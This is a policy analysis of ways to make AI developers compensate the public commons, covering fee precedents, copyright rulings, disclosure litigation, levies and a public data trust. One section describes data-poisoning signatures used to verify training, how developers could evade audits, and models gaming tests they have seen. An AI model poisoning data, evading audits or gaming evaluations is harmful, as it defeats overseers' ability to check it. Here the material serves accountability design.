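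The dispute led to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO's members adopted in 2011. Together, companies that use the network pay about $28 million a year, set at half of the network's estimated running costs in 2010. In addition, a manufacturer that receives a virus with pandemic potential signs a contract with WHO. A vaccine maker has to choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10 percent of the vaccine it makes in a pandemic, reserving at least 10 percent for WHO at affordable prices, or licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.

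Companies paid well over $200 million in the framework's first decade. The framework's target for a single year is nearly 4,000 times what the Cali Fund collected in twenty months. In their contracts, companies also promise WHO roughly a tenth of the world's future production of pandemic influenza vaccine. Those promises have not been tested in an influenza pandemic, and a government could still ban exports from a factory on its territory.

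The framework seems to have done little harm to research. University laboratories sign a less demanding contract that asks them only to consider contributing. The framework does not cover seasonal influenza viruses, and national laws on access to genetic resources have sometimes delayed the exchange of their samples. A single standard contract may therefore be easier for scientists than negotiating separately with each country.

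WHO's network can insist on a contract because it has samples that companies need. That leverage weakens when a company can use a genetic sequence instead. In 2013, after Chinese scientists posted the sequence of a new H7N9 bird flu, researchers elsewhere synthesised the genes and began making a candidate vaccine before any sample reached them. Makers of mRNA vaccines routinely start from a sequence. The contract takes effect when a company receives biological material, so a company that works only from downloaded data can avoid signing it.

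WHO's members have been trying to close this gap for other diseases. The Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025, provides for a system covering both samples and sequences. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO, donating at least half of that. The agreement leaves the working details to an annex, and countries cannot sign the agreement until WHO's assembly adopts the annex.

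The assembly asked for a text by May 2026. Early that year, negotiators were still divided over how far to control the data. Many developing countries wanted everyone who downloaded sequences to register and accept binding terms. Several wealthy countries with large drug industries resisted, partly because scientists need to share data quickly in an outbreak. A registration rule would give the system some of the leverage that physical samples give the influenza framework, unless databases outside the system offered the same sequences without conditions.

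### Fees for works out of copyright

In a "paying public domain", anyone may use a work whose copyright has expired, but commercial users pay a fee to the state or an arts fund. Victor Hugo argued for a version of this in 1878, proposing that publishers be free to print dead authors' works if they paid a small fee to support young writers. Because the fee does not require a living owner, it is the closest precedent for charging an AI developer that trains on a novel from 1850.

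Argentina introduced a fee for using public-domain works in 1958 to finance its national arts fund, and Uruguay has charged one too. A 1976 model copyright law for developing countries recommended the fee, and several African countries adopted it. Elsewhere, such fees were often short-lived. France ended a levy on older literary works in the 1970s, Brazil repealed its scheme in 1983 after about ten years, and Italy dropped its own in the 1990s.

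Few comparable figures exist on how much money these fees raise. The best evidence that a fee can produce a dependable income comes from Argentina. When President Javier Milei's government proposed closing the arts fund in late 2023, the fund's defenders replied that the fee largely paid for it. Collecting the fee there is fairly easy for plays and concerts, because the societies that collect royalties for living authors already deal with the theatres. Collecting it from a publisher or website in another country is much harder.

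The fee also burdens cultural work. A small theatre that chooses Shakespeare because it can't afford a living playwright has to pay anyway, and an editor of old texts has to find out whether an edition counts as commercial. For AI training, a national fee would also have to reach companies that copied public-domain books abroad, since digital libraries in many countries offer them free.

### Italy's charges for heritage images

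Italy now charges for images of old works in a different way, through its 2004 heritage code. Museums and other public bodies can require permission and a fee for commercial reproductions of the cultural property they hold, however long ago the artist died. In 2022 a court in Venice ordered the German puzzle maker Ravensburger to stop using Leonardo da Vinci's *Vitruvian Man*, which belongs to a museum in the city. In 2023 a court in Florence ordered the publisher of the magazine *GQ Italia* to pay €50,000 over a cover that blended Michelangelo's *David* with a photograph of a model. The publisher owed €20,000 for the unpaid fee and €30,000 for the way the magazine had altered the image.

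The museum can control who sets up a camera in its galleries, but millions of photographs of *David* are already in circulation. It has to find and sue each user to make them pay for those, and its power to do so ends at Italy's border. A court in Stuttgart ruled in 2024 that Italy could not apply the code to Ravensburger's sales outside Italy.

The charges also affected scholarship. When the culture ministry set minimum fees in 2023, art historians protested that they would have to pay to illustrate their research, and in 2024 the ministry widened the exemptions for academic publishing. In 2022, Italy's Court of Auditors had already criticised the sale of individual images as outdated and favoured open access. A few court awards don't show that the fees bring in more than they cost to administer and enforce. Collecting fees from an AI developer that had gathered images from across the web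 would be even harder, because one model may have been trained on millions of pictures held by thousands of institutions.

### Levies on copying equipment

Private-copying levies collect payment without tracking individual users. They began with tape recorders in West Germany, where people were copying music at home and the composers' collecting society wanted to be paid. The society asked sellers to record the identity of everyone who bought a machine, but the Federal Court of Justice refused in 1964 because checking what people copied at home would invade their privacy. The next year the legislature charged the manufacturers instead, so buyers paid slightly more for a recorder and nobody had to check what they taped.

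Many European countries now apply such levies to phones, memory cards and hard drives. EU law lets a country permit private copying only if rightholders receive fair compensation. France alone has collected more than €200 million a year. Compliance is relatively good because the state deals with a limited number of manufacturers and importers, although collecting societies have had to sue foreign online sellers, including Amazon. The levies have little effect on research because scientists need no permission and pay only slightly more for a hard drive.

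A levy on everyone also charges people who owe nothing. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country may not apply a private-copying levy indiscriminately to equipment bought for clearly unrelated purposes, such as a company's office disks. Spain tried paying rightholders from general taxation instead, but the court rejected this in 2016 because it did not ensure that the people who made private copies bore the cost. Spain returned to an equipment levy in 2017.

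A levy can also remain in force after people stop using the technology it covers. In 1992 the United States put a small charge on digital audio recorders and blank media but left out general-purpose computers. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that an early portable MP3 player was not covered, partly because it copied its files from a computer's hard drive. People moved their music to computers, and the levy lost most of its purpose. A levy on AI chatbots could have the same problem if it defined the product too narrowly.

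The collecting societies still do a weaker form of tracing when they divide the money. French law reserves a quarter for cultural projects such as festivals and the training of artists. For music, half of the rest goes to authors and composers, a quarter to performers and a quarter to producers. The societies then use sales, broadcasts and surveys to estimate whose work people copied, so a musician whose work listeners often copy but radio stations seldom play may receive very little.

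AI developers that sell subscriptions would be as easy to find as importers of phones, so a state could collect from them without examining their training data. Dividing the proceeds would be harder. Private-copying levies compensate rights holders, most of whom can join a society that keeps records of their work. Wikipedia editors and forum contributors usually have no such society, and a novelist whose copyright has expired has no rights left to compensate. France's practice of reserving a quarter of levy revenue for cultural projects is a better model for the commons, because a public body could give that money to the organisations that maintain shared material without working out what each contributor was owed.

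## Legal texts and rulings: can a state attach duties to public data

Although a government cannot withhold a public web page as it can a radio frequency or a grant, it can regulate what people do with things it does not own, as it does by setting speed limits for private cars. A legislature can also create or change rights over information, because it writes property law.

### Who owns each kind of source

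The US Supreme Court has been wary of letting a private company regain control of a public-domain work. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), a company had copied a television series whose copyright had lapsed and sold it under its own name. Fox tried to use trademark law to make the company credit the original. The Court refused, because such a duty would work like a copyright that never expires. But in *Golan v. Holder* (2012), the Court let Congress restore copyright in foreign works that Americans had been using freely. The restored rights went to private owners and will expire, as the Constitution requires of copyright. A permanent fee payable to the government would need some other legal basis, such as the power to tax.

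An openly licensed work belongs to its author. A US appeals court held in 2008 that a programmer could sue for copyright infringement when a company ignored the conditions of an open-source licence. The government is not a party to these licences and gains no rights under them.

Governments own some of what they publish. The British government holds copyright in its publications, though it releases most of them under an open licence. In the United States, where federal employees' writing is in the public domain, even privately written rules may become free to copy once they are law. In April 2026 a federal appeals court found that a website's copying of building codes was likely fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026).

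EU law generally lets anyone reuse public bodies' documents on equal terms. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting those bodies charge very large companies more and set special conditions for them. This would make giving something back a condition of using the data. It would work only on companies that still need something from a public body, and developers already have copies of most older documents.

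Copyrighted web pages also have private owners, often the writers and not the sites that host them. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed a suit by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that scraped public posts. He held that X could not use state law to build a private copyright system over posts its users had written. American states face the same limit because federal law bars them from creating rights equivalent to copyright, so a California fee for copying web text would be open to legal challenge. A duty to disclose sources is safer from that challenge because it gives nobody a right to stop the copying.

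### American rulings on training

In the United States, a developer can train on a copyrighted work without permission if the training is fair use. Courts assess this defence mainly on four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the work's market. They are more sympathetic to a "transformative" use, which serves a new purpose.

The courts had not settled the question by November 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). Two federal judges in California had ruled for developers in June 2025. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was highly transformative and therefore fair, but that the company had no right to build a permanent library of pirated copies. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm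 to their market. He thought training would often be unlawful because a flood of AI-written books could depress sales of human-written ones, a theory known as market dilution. The authors have since asked him for permission to appeal, arguing that judges have already ruled differently (Law360, *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*).

Ross Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, lost a copyright case in September 2026 over a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. The opinions were free for anyone to use, but Ross trained the system on about 25,000 memos. The contractors who wrote the memos took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries that editors at the legal database Westlaw add to each opinion. The trial judge found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves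 (2026) affirmed this for the Third Circuit appeals court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* and called the dispute "an ordinary copyright case". TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the court thought Ross's use "minimally transformative at best" because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw.

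The court stressed that Ross's system only returned existing passages and wrote nothing new, so the ruling may not extend to chatbots. But copyright lawyers expect other plaintiffs to test the reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. For commons-derived data, the case shows that a public record can come with privately owned material. A developer who trains on court opinions owes nothing for them, but may have to leave out the summaries printed above them.

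The biggest pending case combines suits against OpenAI and Microsoft by the New York Times, the Authors Guild and others. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein in September to decide it without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. The publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the federal government is among those arguing for fair use. A government that holds this view is unlikely to ask Congress to impose a fee on the same training.

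Another federal judge in California is weighing music publishers' claims that Anthropic misused song lyrics. At a hearing on 30 October, she called the company's fair-use arguments "slippery" (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). The pace of new cases has not slowed. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counts eight new AI copyright suits that month.

### What the settlements paid for

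Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle the part of their copyright case that it had lost. A judge gave final approval in July 2026 and set aside about $101.5 million for the authors' lawyers (Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*). *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic had stored more than seven million pirated books. The settlement covers only about 480,000 works, at roughly $3,000 each before fees, because many of the files were duplicates and a work qualified only if its owner had registered the copyright in time, which volunteer editors and bloggers rarely do.

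Anthropic paid because of how it had obtained the books. It did not buy a licence for future training or accept any duty to the public, and it could have avoided most of the cost by buying and scanning second-hand copies, which Judge Alsup had also found to be fair use. In late 2025 Universal Music settled with the music generator Udio, and Warner Music settled with Udio's rival Suno. Both deals included licences for future products, and the payments again go to private rightholders.

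### Rulings in the EU and the UK

EU law has a statutory exception for text and data mining, where American law relies on fair use. Under a 2019 directive, anyone may copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not reserved the right. For works online, the reservation has to be machine-readable. Research organisations and cultural institutions may mine works for scientific research even if the owner objects.

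German courts have applied the mining exception differently to datasets and to models. In December 2025, an appeals court in Hamburg held that the exception protected LAION, a nonprofit that had copied a photographer's image while building a dataset for training image generators. In November 2025, a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Because ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics almost word for word, the court concluded that the model's weights contained copies of them. It held that the exception did not cover such copies. OpenAI disagreed and said it was considering an appeal. The EU's Court of Justice can settle differences between national courts, and a Hungarian court referred a case about Google's chatbot to it in 2025.

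Britain allows text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research. Its main case, brought by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, did not decide whether training on copyrighted work is infringement, because Getty dropped that claim during the trial. It had no evidence that the training had happened in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the model was itself an infringing copy, since the weights did not store any of the photographs. Getty won only a limited trademark claim over generated images that carried its watermark.

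The Getty case also shows that a condition on training can be easy to avoid. If a country attaches duties to copying, a developer can copy the data elsewhere and still sell the finished model in that country.

### Making an exception conditional

When a developer needs permission to use data, the owner or the government can ask for something in exchange. Under fair use, the developer infringes nothing and has no reason to bargain with them. A judge who finds a use fair cannot also require the company to publish its safety tests.

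A legislature could restore the opportunity to attach duties by first requiring permission to train on copyrighted works, then exempting developers that meet certain conditions. The EU's exception already has this form, although its conditions protect copyright owners rather than the public. A legislature could also require developers to disclose their sources, give researchers access or pay into a fund to qualify for the exemption.

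Suppose a developer wants to train on 20 million copyrighted pages, and finding and paying the owners would cost $30 a page, or $600 million. It would readily accept a copyright exemption with a condition that cost $50 million to meet. But if a court had already called the training fair, the developer would have no reason to spend the $50 million. Without such a ruling, it would still avoid the condition by training abroad if that cost an extra $20 million, unless the condition also applied to models sold in the country.

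Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, propose that US law create a "learnright", a new exclusive right to license works for AI training. They would give it to copyright holders and expect the market to divide revenue reasonably. Congress could in principle create such a right and attach public duties to exemptions from it. Either way, the leverage comes from private copyright, so it is greatest for newspaper articles and disappears for a novel from 1850, which is out of copyright and where the public has the best claim to benefit.

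### Whether share-alike licences bind a model

If a language model counted as an adaptation of Wikipedia, the share-alike condition in the encyclopedia's CC BY-SA licence might oblige the developer to release the weights on the same terms. Authors would then have created an access duty without any help from the government. To enforce it, they would have to show four things:

1. The developer did something that copyright controls, such as copying an article.
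2. No exception allowed it.
3. The model contains enough of the article to count as adapted material.
4. The developer shared the model with the public.

*Generative AI and Creative Commons Licences*, an article from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, examines the first three. It finds that the relevant copying is difficult to trace through training. The licence's wording adds to the problem because a "technical modification", such as a change of file format, does not create adapted material. A developer could argue that splitting an article into tokens is only a change of format.

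Copyright exceptions are a more serious obstacle because they override the licence. The Institute's article concludes that share-alike obligations become marginal wherever such exceptions prevail.

If no exception applies, the outcome depends on what remains in the model. Copyright protects an article's wording but not its facts, so a model that has only learned the date of a battle from Wikipedia contains nothing the licence covers. If a model can recite the article, its weights would contain a copy under the Munich court's reasoning but might not under the London court's. Even under the Munich court's reasoning, a few memorised articles would hardly show that the model's other billions of weights are an adaptation of Wikipedia. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells only answers can also argue that it has never shared the model.

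American courts have yet to decide the matter. Anonymous programmers sued OpenAI and Microsoft over source code taken from public GitHub repositories. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case in September 2026 because they had not given enough notice that they wanted to argue about what went into the AI.

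The Institute's article describes one way to make share-alike effective. Authors would reserve their rights through the EU's opt-out, which removes the exception, and then offer a special licence that permits training. The licence would require developers to pass share-alike terms to everyone who received the model, and require those recipients to pass the terms on to people who generated text with it. This could work for a project with one owner. But Wikipedia's volunteers keep the copyright in what they write, so it is doubtful whether the Wikimedia Foundation could reserve rights for all of them. Developers could also still train in countries without an opt-out.

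### Compelled speech and California's disclosure law

The US Constitution limits duties to disclose as well as duties to pay. The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak, and courts judge disclosure laws by one of three tests. Under strict scrutiny, which the government usually fails, the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The *Central Hudson* test, for commercial speech, requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The most lenient test, from *Zauderer*, covers facts that are uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome to disclose.

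Elon Musk's company xAI is using the First Amendment to challenge AB 2013, the California law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case proceeds. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help customers choose between models, for example by showing whether a model was trained on medical data. He applied the *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech and found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to. He also rejected xAI's claim that the law was too vague, because a precise list of topics follows the phrase "high-level summary".

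The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. It had not ruled by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The law remains in force, and Bernal has paused his proceedings until the appeal is over. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The law is weak on this point because its list of topics is open-ended.

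In its appeal, xAI argues that California's only stated interest is "consumer curiosity", and that this cannot justify compelled speech (MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026)). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* describes a brief on the other side that argues for substantial leeway for laws that give people accurate information about products. Both arguments are about customers, so a state defending a law meant to help Wikipedia's editors find out who had used their work would have to show that this interest is also substantial.

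The Ninth Circuit has distinguished between facts and opinions before. In 2024 it blocked parts of another California law, which made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation, because this forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. A list of data sources is much closer to plain fact. But xAI also wants courts to confine *Zauderer* to misleading advertising or speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, warns that this limit could endanger AI safety disclosure and familiar rules on finance, health and the environment. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* share this fear.

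### Trade secrets and conditions on selling

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and a trade secret can count as property. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), about test data that companies had to submit before they could sell pesticides. The Supreme Court held that disclosing the data was not a taking if the company knew the rules when it submitted them. Disclosure could be a taking if the company submitted the data in the years when the law promised confidentiality.

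xAI argues in the California case both that the state is seizing its trade secrets outright and that the law interferes with them too severely. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no trade-secret case in which the first argument has succeeded. To decide the second, a court must weigh the economic damage, the public purpose, and whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret. A developer might have a valuable method for choosing web pages, but it can say that it filters its data without revealing the method. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their summaries without apparent difficulty. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that Judge Bernal found xAI had not identified its secrets precisely enough.

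The argument is stronger for older models. AB 2013 became law in September 2024 but covers models released since January 2022, including some whose developers could not have known about it. Companies sometimes win such cases. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made each cigarette brand's ingredients public, although the state had an obvious interest in smokers' health. A legislature can reduce the risk of losing by announcing the duty in advance and by having sensitive details sent to a regulator. California's separate safety law, SB 53, lets companies redact trade secrets, which makes the law easier to defend in court but gives readers less information.

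In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court let the government make disclosure a condition of selling a product. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it refused to let the government take part of farmers' raisin crops as a condition of selling the rest. It held that selling raisins is not a special government benefit, unlike a permit to sell dangerous pesticides. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon resembles the pesticide, so a state could probably require its developer to submit safety tests before selling it. A demand for the model's weights or company shares in exchange for public data looks more like the demand for raisins.

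### Which instruments depend on public ownership

A government can impose safety rules, taxes and conditions on selling a model without owning any of the training data. But it needs some kind of ownership, or at least control of access, to charge for the data itself.

| Instrument | Needs public ownership or control of data? | Covers a developer that uses no commons-derived data? | Main legal limit in the US |
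|---|---|---|---|
| Safety or disclosure rule | No | Yes | Compelled speech and trade secrets |
| Tax on revenue or profit | No | Yes | Taxes that single out a few speakers |
| Condition on selling a model | No | Yes | Demands for property unrelated to the product's dangers |
| Conditional copyright exception | No, but someone must hold copyright | No | Fair use, which may already allow the training |
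| Licence for restricted government data | Yes | No | Conditions on speech outside the agreement |
| Royalty on public-domain text | Yes, or a new statutory right | No | Limits on Congress's copyright power, and federal law for the states |
| Company shares as payment for public data | Yes | No | Compensation for taking property |

A tax seems the safest of these, but courts could still object to its design. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used, partly because an exemption for small users left only a handful of publishers paying it. A levy on training that exempted all but the largest AI companies might invite the same objection, if courts treated a chatbot's answers as speech. A tax on the revenue of all large digital businesses would be easier to defend, but harder to describe as repayment to the commons because it would also charge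 companies that had never trained a model.

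## Proposals for a data trust, levies and public shareholding

Since 2023, researchers, companies and politicians have proposed ways to collect money or shares from AI developers. Chan and Bradley's public data trust would license web data to developers for a share of their revenue. Open Future, the French developer Mistral AI and India's commerce ministry would let developers train first and charge them once they sell a model. US Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking half the shares of the largest AI companies.

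| Proposal | Trigger | Who pays | Amount | Who receives it | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data trust (2023) | Use of the trust's data | Commercial developers of general-purpose models | A negotiated share of revenue | Funds for artists and the digital commons | Research |
| Open Future's levy (November 2026) | Sale in the EU of access to a model trained on public content | The seller | A percentage of EU revenue from model access | Creators and rightholders, and stewards of public content | Research and open-source release |
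| India's working paper (December 2025) | Commercial launch of a model trained on copyrighted works | The developer | A royalty linked to revenue | Registered rightholders | Models not yet on sale |
| Mistral AI's levy (2026) | Commercial supply of a model in Europe | The provider | 1 to 1.5 percent of revenue | A European fund for new content and culture | Non-commercial providers |
| Sanders's bill (June 2026) | $200 million in annual AI sales | The company, including data-centre and robotics firms | Half its shares, once | The American public, through a fund | Companies below the threshold |

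Apart from the trust, all of these schemes apply only once a company has sales. Paul Keller of Open Future explains in Bot Populi's *Who Pays for the Commons* that when a developer copies a page, nobody knows what it will be worth to the model, and dealing with each owner would cost too much. Once the developer is selling a product, the state can measure its revenue. But a levy on sales raises money without giving the public any say in how developers train or test their models, while the trust is meant to provide both.

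### The public data trust

In a trust, a board of trustees manages property for other people's benefit. The data trust Chan and Bradley propose would be a national body in a country with many AI developers, such as the United States or Britain. Its trustees would represent a wide range of the public and report regularly to the legislature. They would manage web pages used for pre-training and people's ratings of model answers used in later stages of training.

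The trust would crawl the web itself, perhaps starting from Common Crawl, and document what it collected. If a site prohibited scraping, its users could choose to add their work and gain bargaining power. The trust could ask people to transfer their data from companies such as Google and Meta, or the government could order those companies to hand over the user data they hold. Chan and Bradley think public control of such data would be far better than private control. But they also imagine a government pressing the trust for data to train a model for its intelligence services, so they want the trust to be as independent as a central bank.

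Developers would negotiate a licence with the trust. Besides royalties, the licence could require audits and limits on how customers use the model. Royalties from an image generator might pay for grants to artists, and as models took over more kinds of work, the money could support more of the public.

A developer that can scrape the web itself needs a reason to sign with a data trust. Chan and Bradley consider a ban on scraping infeasible, partly because researchers and archivists scrape too. They suggest a law requiring the trust's authorisation to train a commercial model on scraped data. A weaker alternative is a certificate like the Fair Trade label, which would work only if enough customers cared about it. The trust could also attract developers by doing the tedious work of collecting and cleaning data, and the law could let it license pages that are still under copyright.

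### Checking what a developer trained on

The trust would need to establish that a developer used the trust's data and no other data, and that the model on sale is the one the trust checked.

For the first, it would hide digital signatures in the data. A signature is an unusual input paired with a secret key, such as an invented phrase always followed by the same random code. A model trained on the data should complete the phrase with the code, and any other model almost certainly would not. The technique comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples to control a model's behavior. Attackers have made an image model give a chosen caption to a chosen picture by altering 0.01 percent of its training data.

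A useful signature has to be hard for the developer to find, and the model has to learn it in a single pass without getting worse at anything else. Chan and Bradley did not know whether any method could meet all these requirements. A developer might weaken the signatures by changing how it trains, for instance by stopping early. A signature also cannot show whether the developer mixed in its own data.

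The trust would use a method called proof-of-learning to detect whether a developer had used other data. The developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, throughout training and records which data it used between one checkpoint and the next. The trust first confirms that the starting weights were random, which rules out starting from a model trained on private data. It then picks some checkpoints, repeats the training from each one to the next checkpoint, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. If they differ by more than small hardware variations would explain, the record is false.

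Repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the original, so the trust has to choose a sample. Suppose a run has 1,000 equal stretches and the developer secretly used its own data in ten of them. Repeating 50 stretches at random would take 5 percent of the original computing power and leave about a 60 percent chance of missing all ten. Repeating 200 would cut that chance to about 11 percent but take 20 percent of the original computing power. One proposed shortcut is to check the stretches in which the weights changed most. A developer who knew this might be able to spread its own data thinly, and no selection method came with a formal guarantee.

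The last check is easiest if the developer rents its computers. The trust gives the cloud company a hash of the approved weights, a short code that changes if the weights do, and the company refuses to run weights that don't match. If the developer owns its computers, the trust can send secret test questions to the model on sale and compare its word probabilities with those of the approved weights. The trust needs a copy of the weights to do this, but they are a company's most valuable secret, and Chan and Bradley concede that the trust can do little without them. The trust would also have to keep checking, because companies update their models after release.

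Even with perfect verification, none of the current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could pass a test for using only the trust's data, because all three companies also use private datasets, customers' chats and synthetic data. The trust could allow some outside data, but then it would have to judge where each dataset came from. Chan and Bradley recommended setting up the trust early, before synthetic data could weaken its bargaining position. When they wrote, they knew of no effort to build a trust for training data.

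### What the trust could do for safety

Of the five schemes, only the trust would require audits in exchange for access to data. In Chan and Bradley's description, these audits mostly protect the quality of online information. An auditor would check that a model's answers are good enough and that its filters catch bad ones. Limits on how many requests a customer can send would make it harder to flood the web with generated text.

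The trust could go further and refuse data to any developer that would not let outsiders test whether its model helps people make weapons. Chan and Bradley want it to use its control of the data to separate hazardous material from the main training set where possible, and to keep important test questions, including those that test whether a model seeks power, out of the training data. A model that has seen the questions can score well without having the quality the test is meant to measure. The trust would also pay for and publish data that make models safer, such as people's ratings of harmful answers. Companies have too little reason to buy such data themselves, because much of the benefit goes to people who are not their customers.

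But this leverage is probably weakest over the companies that matter most for safety. A frontier developer already has copies of most of the public web, and it can generate synthetic data with models that smaller companies lack. Refusing it data for its next model would not let the trust recall the previous one. Chan and Bradley suggest that the trust keep some of the royalties for its own costs, to protect it from political pressure. This would also give it an incentive to be lenient, because refusing a licence on safety grounds would cut its budget.

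The University of Southampton's *Creative Sovereignty Policy Brief* avoids the first of these problems by making payment, disclosure of training data and audits conditions of entering the British market. A developer that collected its own data would still have to meet these conditions unless it stayed out of Britain.

### Levies on selling a model

Open Future published its levy proposal on 10 November 2026 as a contribution to a European Commission consultation on copyright. In return for losing their opt-out, copyright owners would get a legal claim to payment that they could not sign away, and collecting societies would manage it. They could still put work behind a paywall and sell licences to it, and the levy would not affect their rights when a chatbot looks up a page to answer a question. A newspaper with a paywall would keep most of its bargaining power, while a blogger who avoids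 a paywall to reach more readers would have only a claim on the fund.

Part of the creators' money would be reserved for authors and performers, because licensing fees go to whoever holds the rights, which may be a publisher or record label (Rijo, 2026, *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*). Museums, public broadcasters, libraries and open knowledge projects would count as stewards.

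A university that released a model under an open-source licence would owe nothing, but a cloud company that sold access to the same model would have to pay. Open Future has yet to decide exactly who would have to pay, how large each share of the fund should be, or how to measure what it calls "deemed model access". A measure of this kind seems necessary for companies that build a model into a free product. A search engine that shows AI answers earns its money from advertising, so it has no sales of model access on which to charge a percentage.

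*Beyond AI and copyright* (Keller, 2025) first set out the idea, proposing a levy that would also have funded public AI systems. The November mechanism sends the money only to rightholders and stewards, and mostly to rightholders. That may make it easier to pass, since copyright owners are well organised. Open Future consulted two potential payers, Mistral and the German developer Black Forest Labs, but says the proposal is its own.

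The levy Mistral proposes would shield developers from liability for training on anything accessible on the web. AFP reports that the proposed rate is 1 to 1.5 percent, and that the French news site Mediapart had recently accused the company of training on *Harry Potter* and other copyrighted books. Mistral therefore has an interest in legal protection, and in a charge that its larger American competitors would also have to pay. The proceeds could help novelists or film-makers but might not help pay for Wikipedia's servers.

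India's proposal stays closest to copyright. The first part of the ministry's working paper is dated 8 December 2025 (Dahiya, *Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training*). The committee behind it rejected both a free exception for training and voluntary licensing (European Commission IP Helpdesk, *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing*, 2025). Instead, every developer would automatically receive a licence, and a single body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the royalties. Some royalties would be retrospective (BananaIP, *Use of copyright works for AI in India*). Retrospective royalties address a problem that defeats many other schemes, which is that developers already have the data. LexisNexis reported that the government was likely to amend the Copyright Act next.

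All of these charges are compulsory, and probably have to be. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* discusses a language-model project that has in effect created a levy by contract. It argues that large commercial developers would never join such an arrangement voluntarily. The Cali Fund for genetic data has received very little money, which supports that view.

The EU may act on the idea. In March 2026 the European Parliament called for fair remuneration of rightholders (European Commission, 2026), and the Commission is considering a targeted legislative proposal in early 2027 (MLex, *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU*, 2026). Germany sent the Commission a paper on 27 November that would base payment on AI output that competes directly with human work (Mills, *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output*, 2026). Such a charge would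 fit the harm to publishers well, but the developer of a tool that wrote only software might owe nothing to the open-source projects used to train it. Creative Commons instead asks for a levy without any individual right to payment, which would leave the whole fund free for shared infrastructure (*Key Issues*, 2026).

### What a levy would raise

A company that earns €2 billion a year from selling access to its models in the EU would owe €30 million under a 1.5 percent levy, however much it earns elsewhere. If 70 percent goes to creators and 30 percent to stewards, creators receive €21 million and stewards €9 million. Three million creators sharing equally would receive €7 each. The €9 million would be a significant sum for libraries whose websites crawlers have knocked offline.

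Companies would need to sell about €67 billion of model access in the EU each year for the fund to raise €1 billion at that rate. A levy at Mistral's rate could therefore pay for a good deal of shared infrastructure, but it would not replace the incomes of many creators.

### A public stake in AI companies

The idea behind Sanders's bill comes from *Sharing the Algorithm*, in which the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose a one-time tax that generative AI companies would pay in shares. They present public ownership as an answer to four harms of AI, beginning with the unauthorised use of millions of copyrighted works. A shorter version, *Let the Public Share in the Rewards of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), applies the tax to "systemically important" companies. Their later essay, *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, puts more weight on investors' expectation that AI will move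 income from workers to shareholders, a reason that would apply equally to a company that had bought all its training data.

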